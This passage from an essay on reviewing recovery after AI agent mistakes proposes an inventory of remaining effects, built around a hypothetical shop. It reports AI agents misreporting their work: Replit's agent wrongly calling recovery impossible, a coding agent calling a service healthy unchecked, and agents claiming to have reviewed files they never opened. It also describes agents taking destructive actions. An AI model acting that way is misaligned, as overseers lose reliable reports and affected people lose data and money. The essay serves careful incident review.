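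*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current advice on handling security incidents. Google's *Example Postmortem* is a model review of an invented outage in a search service for Shakespeare's works. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025) is a draft form on which companies that provide high-risk AI systems would report serious incidents to national authorities. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains when they must report. Wang and colleagues designed their record for research on failed agent runs, not for incidents at companies, but it deals with agents directly.

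| Document | Effects that remain | Evidence that repairs worked | What nobody checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues, advice | No | Yes, in detail | No |
| Google, example review | Total harm only | Yes, a test for ending the incident | No, but unfinished tasks appear |
| European Commission, draft form | All effects, without their present state | No | Planned investigations only |
| Wang and colleagues, research record | Whether the response removed the bad state | A reference to a step in the log | The annotator's uncertainty |

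Nelson and colleagues cover evidence most thoroughly. They recommend that a team check backups for corruption before using them, check restored systems before putting them online, confirm with the people who run those systems that work is back to normal, and keep monitoring afterward. The team ends the recovery when the incident meets set criteria.

In Google's example, engineers send more traffic at 15:32 to servers that seem to be recovering, and a minute later the servers start failing again. The engineers then add capacity, return the traffic in steps starting at 1%, and declare the incident over only after 30 minutes of normal performance. That is a sensible test for a service whose main problem was being down. It would be of little use to the shop's owner, because her website could run normally for a month while three customers kept her $120.

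Neither document has a place for effects like those refunds. Nelson and colleagues want the final report to cover the incident, the response, the recovery and the lessons learned, and they treat notices to affected customers separately, as communication. Google's example gives the harm as a total, an estimated 1.21 billion lost searches. But it names a person for each of its nine follow-up tasks, six of them unfinished, and its status line reads "Complete, action items in progress". That status line is a useful precedent because it lets a team finish a review while making clear that work remains.

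The NIST advice may not apply to an agent's mistake. Nelson and colleagues define an incident partly as something that endangers data or systems "without lawful authority", and the shop's owner had authorized the agent to change her records. They also count a breach of an organization's own rules for using its systems, so a written limit on what the agent may do would make it clearer whether its mistake is an incident.

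Wang and colleagues came closest to recording what remains after an incident. For each failed run, they noted whether anyone responded and whether the response removed the bad state. Something flagged a problem in 31% of their 95 runs, but no response removed the bad state in any run. A review that listed only "actions taken" could have made some of these runs look repaired.

### When a recovery claim decides whether to report

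On the European Commission's draft form, a company describes the effects, estimates how many users they reached, and lists its remedial actions and planned investigations. The form has no field for whether those actions worked. Under the Commission's guidance, though, companies judging whether property damage is serious should consider whether the property can return to its former state and what ripple effects followed. A disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power or water supply, counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. One sign of irreversibility is the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct.

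A claim about recovery can therefore determine whether a company has to report at all. Suppose an AI system deletes essential records in a case that this rule covers, and the company says that its backups are intact. That would make the loss reversible, so the company doesn't report it. Companies have two days to report this kind of disruption. Railway took five days to discover that the dental customer's "fully intact" backups were empty, and a company that made the same mistake here would miss the deadline. The guidance sensibly calls for an initial report whenever it is still unclear whether the disruption is irreversible, as it is when nobody has opened the backup.

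Under the guidance, companies must also tell the authorities before investigating in ways that alter the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples include changing settings and modifying log files. A rollback that erases the agent's conversation could also affect that evaluation. Copying the records before restoring anything is a good habit even for a business with no duty to report.

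Both Commission documents are drafts. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a September 2025 announcement, invited comments and gave August 2026 as the start of the duty. The compliance deadlines for high-risk systems have since moved to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. This change may also delay the first reports. The high-risk areas include employment, law enforcement and essential services, so the shop's agent would almost certainly fall outside them.

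In November 2025, the European Commission published a separate form for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face was reportable under the EU AI Act, but that future incidents may not be.

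*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft guidance has another weakness because it assumes one system failing once, whereas some harm builds up as several systems react to each other. This can happen on a small scale in the shop. If its accounting software reads the three refunds and lowers the month's sales figure, a review that looks only at what the agent did will miss that further effect.

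Companies leave similar gaps when they describe a recovery. Railway, for example, said PocketOS was "back up with all their data." A fuller statement would have included the time of the restored copy, the number of reservations in it, and what PocketOS still had to merge.

### The fields of the inventory

A claim of recovery needs more proof than a claim of damage. One missing file shows that the shop's restore was incomplete, but showing that it was complete would require checking all 24 effects and looking for others. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* about attacks on agents that store and reuse what they learn. One successful attempt proves that an attack works, but recovery has to address every relevant place where the harmful material could become active again.

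They also warn that blocking a bad action doesn't show that its cause is gone. Testers have to let the agent continue and see whether the problem returns. Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence of this kind. They studied agents that change themselves, but the shop's agent has the same problem on a small scale if it saved a note that three customers overpaid.

The proposed inventory has one row for each kind of effect and seven fields.

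| Field | What the reviewer writes |
|---|---|
| Effect | The change, with a count |
| Location | Where the effect now lies and who holds it |
| Others involved | Which people or programs saw it or acted on it |
| Response | Restored, compensated, notified or nothing |
| Check | How, when and by whom, with the result |
| What remains | Anything that still differs from what it should be |
| Person responsible | Who will deal with the remainder |

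The field for others involved is based on the "ripple effects" in the Commission's guidance and Waghmare and Sufi's condition that nobody outside has seen the change. The check follows Nelson and colleagues, and naming a person follows Google's example. The field for what remains is the most important, and it is the weakest part of existing forms.

Three more rows cover later work that the restore erased, actions that the agent repeated after the restore, and anything still unknown. A list of the agent's actions would miss these problems. If there is nothing to report in a row, the reviewer should still write what was checked, such as "None found in the payment ledger up to 5 p.m.", because a blank could mean that nobody looked.

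### The shop's inventory

Suppose the agent worked from 10:00 to 10:20. At 10:40, a colleague corrected a price in one of the 6 files the agent had edited. The owner pressed the restore button at 11:00, found the rest of the damage, and spent the afternoon repairing it. She and her bookkeeper finished this inventory at 5 p.m.

| Effect | Location | Others involved | Response | Check | What remains | Person responsible |
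|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 edited files | Shop's files | Colleague edited 1 | Restored | Colleague compared all 6 with saved copies, 11:30 | Nothing | Owner |
| 2 deleted files | No known copy | None known | Nothing | Owner listed the folder, 11:35 | Both files missing | Owner |
| 1 dropped column | Live database | Packing staff | Restored from last night's copy | Owner compared 5,200 values with the copy, 2:00 | 30 newer orders lack delivery instructions | Colleague |
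| 3 refunds of $40 | Payment company, customers' accounts | 3 customers | 2 compensated, 1 attempt refused | Bookkeeper read the ledger, 4:30 | $40 still owed | Bookkeeper |
| 12 emails | Customers' inboxes | 12 customers, 2 cancelled orders | Notified with a correction | Bookkeeper read the mail log, 4:40: 11 delivered, 1 bounced | 1 customer uncorrected, 2 orders lost | Owner |
| Later work lost: 1 price correction | Shop's files | Colleague | Colleague re-entered it | Owner compared it with the supplier's list, 3:10 | Nothing | Colleague |
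| Repeated actions: none found | Payment company, mail provider | None | Owner deleted the agent's saved note | Bookkeeper searched both records from 11:00 to 5:00 | New check on Wednesday | Bookkeeper |
| Unknown: 1 shell command with no recorded output | Shop's server | Unknown | Nothing | Nobody has checked | Its effect, if any | Owner |

To restore the column, the owner loaded last night's database backup separately and copied only the delivery instructions into the live orders. This kept the morning's orders, which a full restore would have erased. The backup covered 5,200 of the 5,230 orders, so 30 customers still need a phone call.

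She phoned the three customers about the refunds, and all of them agreed to a new charge. The bank refused one of the charges, and the other two bring back $80.

After an afternoon's work, the owner has completely undone only the 6 file edits, the same number as when she pressed the button. But her position is far better, because most orders have their instructions again, most of the money is back, and 11 of the 12 customers have the right information. A single percentage would not show this. "25% recovered" (as a count of effects undone) and "92% of customers notified" are both accurate, but the owner can't work out from either one what she needs to do on Wednesday.

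The most expensive remaining damage may be the two cancelled orders. Customers cancelled them after reading the agent's emails, so neither the agent's log nor the restore tool has a record that the emails were the reason.

### How to word the claim

In this case, "reverted" should become something like this:

"By 5 p.m. on Tuesday, we had restored and checked the 6 edited files, re-entered a colleague's price correction and put delivery instructions back on 5,200 of 5,230 orders. Two files, $40 and 2 cancelled orders are still lost. One customer has not received our correction, and we don't know what one of the agent's commands did."

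The sentence is long, but readers can check every part of it. For a chat message, the owner could shorten it to "6 files restored, column mostly back, 2 files and $40 still missing, 2 orders cancelled." The short version leaves out the unknown command, so it should link to the full list.

An accurate recovery claim gives the object, the count and the time of the check, since a file that was correct at 11:30 may have changed by noon. It uses "restored" only for something put back from a copy, so it doesn't describe a second charge as a restored one. It uses "all" and "fully" only when somebody has counted. Several claims from real incidents would have been accurate with small changes.

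| What the speaker claimed | What the speaker had not checked | Wording that fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent: recovery of the database is impossible | Replit's documentation, or a preview of an earlier version | "I don't know how to restore the database. Try a rollback preview or ask Replit before rebuilding anything." |
| Railway's staff: both backups are "fully intact" | The rows inside them | "Both backups exist and are locked. Nobody has opened them yet." |
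| A coding agent: the service is "deployed and healthy" | Which version was running | "I pushed the fix and the health check passed, but it may have tested the old version." |

The first of these claims was too pessimistic and the other two were too optimistic. Reporting what had been checked and what hadn't would have corrected all three. This practice also protects honest staff. Railway's support team could have sent the second message on the first day without checking anything, and the customer would have known that he couldn't yet rely on the backups.

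A review should say "recovered" without qualification only if every row has "nothing" under what remains and no unknown is left open. An agent's edits to private files can meet that standard, but the shop's incident can't, because 12 people have read a wrong email and the two cancelled orders may never return. The owner can still close the incident once she accepts the remaining losses, with an accurate status such as "Closed on Friday with 2 orders and 2 files lost".

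### Building the list from records

Before restoring anything, the reviewer should copy the evidence, including the agent's session, the tool log, and the current files and database, even if they are damaged. A rollback may delete the session, and the damaged files may contain a colleague's later work. The price correction would have been easy to find if the owner had kept the version she overwrote. Nelson and colleagues likewise recommend preserving the integrity of incident data and of records of investigators' actions.

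Most of the inventory comes from the tool log, which records each tool request the agent made, with the time and the reply. The reviewer should read the log from the beginning of the session, not from when the damage became visible. In the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the original fault typically entered 18% of the way through and typically took another 67% of the run to become visible.

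The review should list every request that could have changed something. Requests made through an editing tool are easy to trace because the log includes the file name. A shell command such as `rm old-*` deletes every file whose name begins with "old-", and the log may not show which files those were. Someone then has to compare the folder with an older copy or ask the people who use it.

The next step is to ask the outside services for all their records from the relevant hours, not only the items in the agent's log. In the shop, the two sets of records look like this.

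| Tuesday, 10:00 to 11:00 | Agent's tool log | Outside service's record | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 3 requests | 4 refunds in the payment ledger | Bookkeeper refunded a returned jacket at 10:35 |
| Emails | 1 request | 12 messages in the mail provider's log | One request contained 12 addresses |

The owner might have counted only one email if she had relied on the tool log alone, and she might have charged an innocent customer for the jacket if she had relied on the payment ledger alone. An item that appears only in the outside record needs an explanation, since it could be somebody else's work or an action the log missed. An item that appears only in the tool log may be a failed request. The reviewer should also recheck the outside records a few days later, because a bank can refuse a charge after the payment company has accepted it.

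Finally, the reviewer should ask whether the agent left anything that will take effect later, such as a saved note, a scheduled job or a program that is still running, and what else reads the affected data. Colleagues are often the best source for the second question, since no log lists everyone who relied on a file.

The agent's report can help with all this, but it can't be the only source. The benchmarks and session studies found many false reports, and a rollback may have erased the agent's record of what it did. Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of their failed runs, the record already contained evidence against the agent's error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent that overlooked such evidence while working may overlook it again while writing the report.

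Their other reason is that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A user would have had no obvious way to tell it from a real report.

An agent could still draft the inventory, since it can read a long log much faster than a person. The owner would then compare the draft with the payment ledger and the mail log, which the agent did not write.

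### Cost, and when a short form is enough

A full inventory is too much work for most mistakes. The shop's might take an hour on top of the repairs, with 15 minutes to read the log, 20 to compare it with the outside records, 10 to ask colleagues and 15 to fill in the table. Nobody should spend an hour documenting a bad edit that took two minutes to undo, and people told to do so will soon stop filling in the form. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's workbook, advises teams to begin with "a very basic postmortem procedure" and adjust it. Nelson and colleagues also consider follow-up reports and meetings most useful after major incidents.

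The size of the inventory depends on the incident. If an agent changed only one file, the inventory needs only one row. In the real sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, about 94% of the damaging episodes affected the code or other project files, and many of those would need only a few rows.

A short form is enough when all of these conditions hold:

- The tool log is complete and shows that the agent changed only files that the checkpoint covers.
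- Nobody else edited or used those files between the agent's change and the restore.
- A person or a program compared every restored file with its saved copy.
- The agent left no saved note, scheduled job or running program connected with the mistake.

The form could then read: "The agent edited 4 files between 10:04 and 10:09. They were restored at 10:15. All 4 match their saved copies. The log contains no other changes, and nobody else had used the files." In Waghmare and Sufi's classification, this is an R1 action whose undo somebody has checked.

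A single external effect requires the full set of fields, but only for that effect. The number of changes is a poor guide to which form a review needs. The short form is enough when an agent edits 200 private files and restores them all correctly, but not when it sends one email to a customer.

Shell commands make the first condition hard to meet, because coding agents run them constantly and the log may not show what they changed. Requiring the long form after every command would make reviews too burdensome again. A program could find changed files by comparing the whole project folder before and after each session. If the agent also had no access to the internet or live databases, its commands couldn't have changed anything there. The short form would be reasonable for most sessions with both measures in place, but if neither is, the reviewer should list the commands' effects as unknown.

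### Incomplete logs

An inventory built from records will miss whatever the records missed. This is a serious objection because a neat table looks complete, and a reader may trust it more than a vague message that everything seems fine. Wang and colleagues noted that gaps are common in the records of agent frameworks, and Shah and Kathrotia found the same in ordinary logs of tool calls.

Outside records can fill some gaps in the agent's log, since the payment company lists refunds whether or not the agent logged them. But some services keep no history that a customer can read, and a reviewer won't request records from a service they don't know the agent used. A reviewer can reduce the second risk by starting from the agent's permissions. If the shop's agent had passwords for the payment company, the mail provider and a supplier's ordering site, the owner should check all three, even though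 the supplier never appears in the log.

The objection still gives reviewers a reason to treat the inventory as a minimum. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can make an incident look smaller than it is and allow it to continue unnoticed elsewhere. The row for unknowns should list the periods and services the records don't cover, for example "no log from 10:12 to 10:16". If there is no log at all, the reviewer can still list what people have noticed, but shouldn't use the word "recovered".

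### Box-ticking

People who fill in forms under pressure write "checked" when they haven't checked. An inventory might make this worse, because a false entry in an official document carries more weight than a careless message. The Commission's draft form offers little protection, because the person submitting it affirms that the information is correct to the best of their knowledge, and someone who has never looked at the restored system can honestly affirm that.

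A better form requires the result of the check instead of a yes or no. "Ledger shows 2 new charges of $40 at 4:30" takes a few seconds longer to write than "refunds checked", but nobody can write it honestly without opening the ledger, and anyone can later check it against the ledger.

A second person should review the inventory, perhaps by repeating the check for one or two rows. Google's *Postmortem Culture* says that an unreviewed postmortem "might as well never have existed" and encourages regular review sessions. If a row turns out to be wrong, the rest need checking too, since Yang and colleagues' findings suggest that unfaithful claims cluster in the same reports.

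A one-person shop has nobody to do the second check. The agent would be a weak substitute, since agents in Smyth and colleagues' tests often claimed to have reviewed files they had never opened. The owner could save the ledger page and the mail log with the inventory and ask her accountant to look at them at the end of the month. The accountant would be reading the payment company's records, so the check wouldn't depend on how confident the owner or the agent had been at the time.
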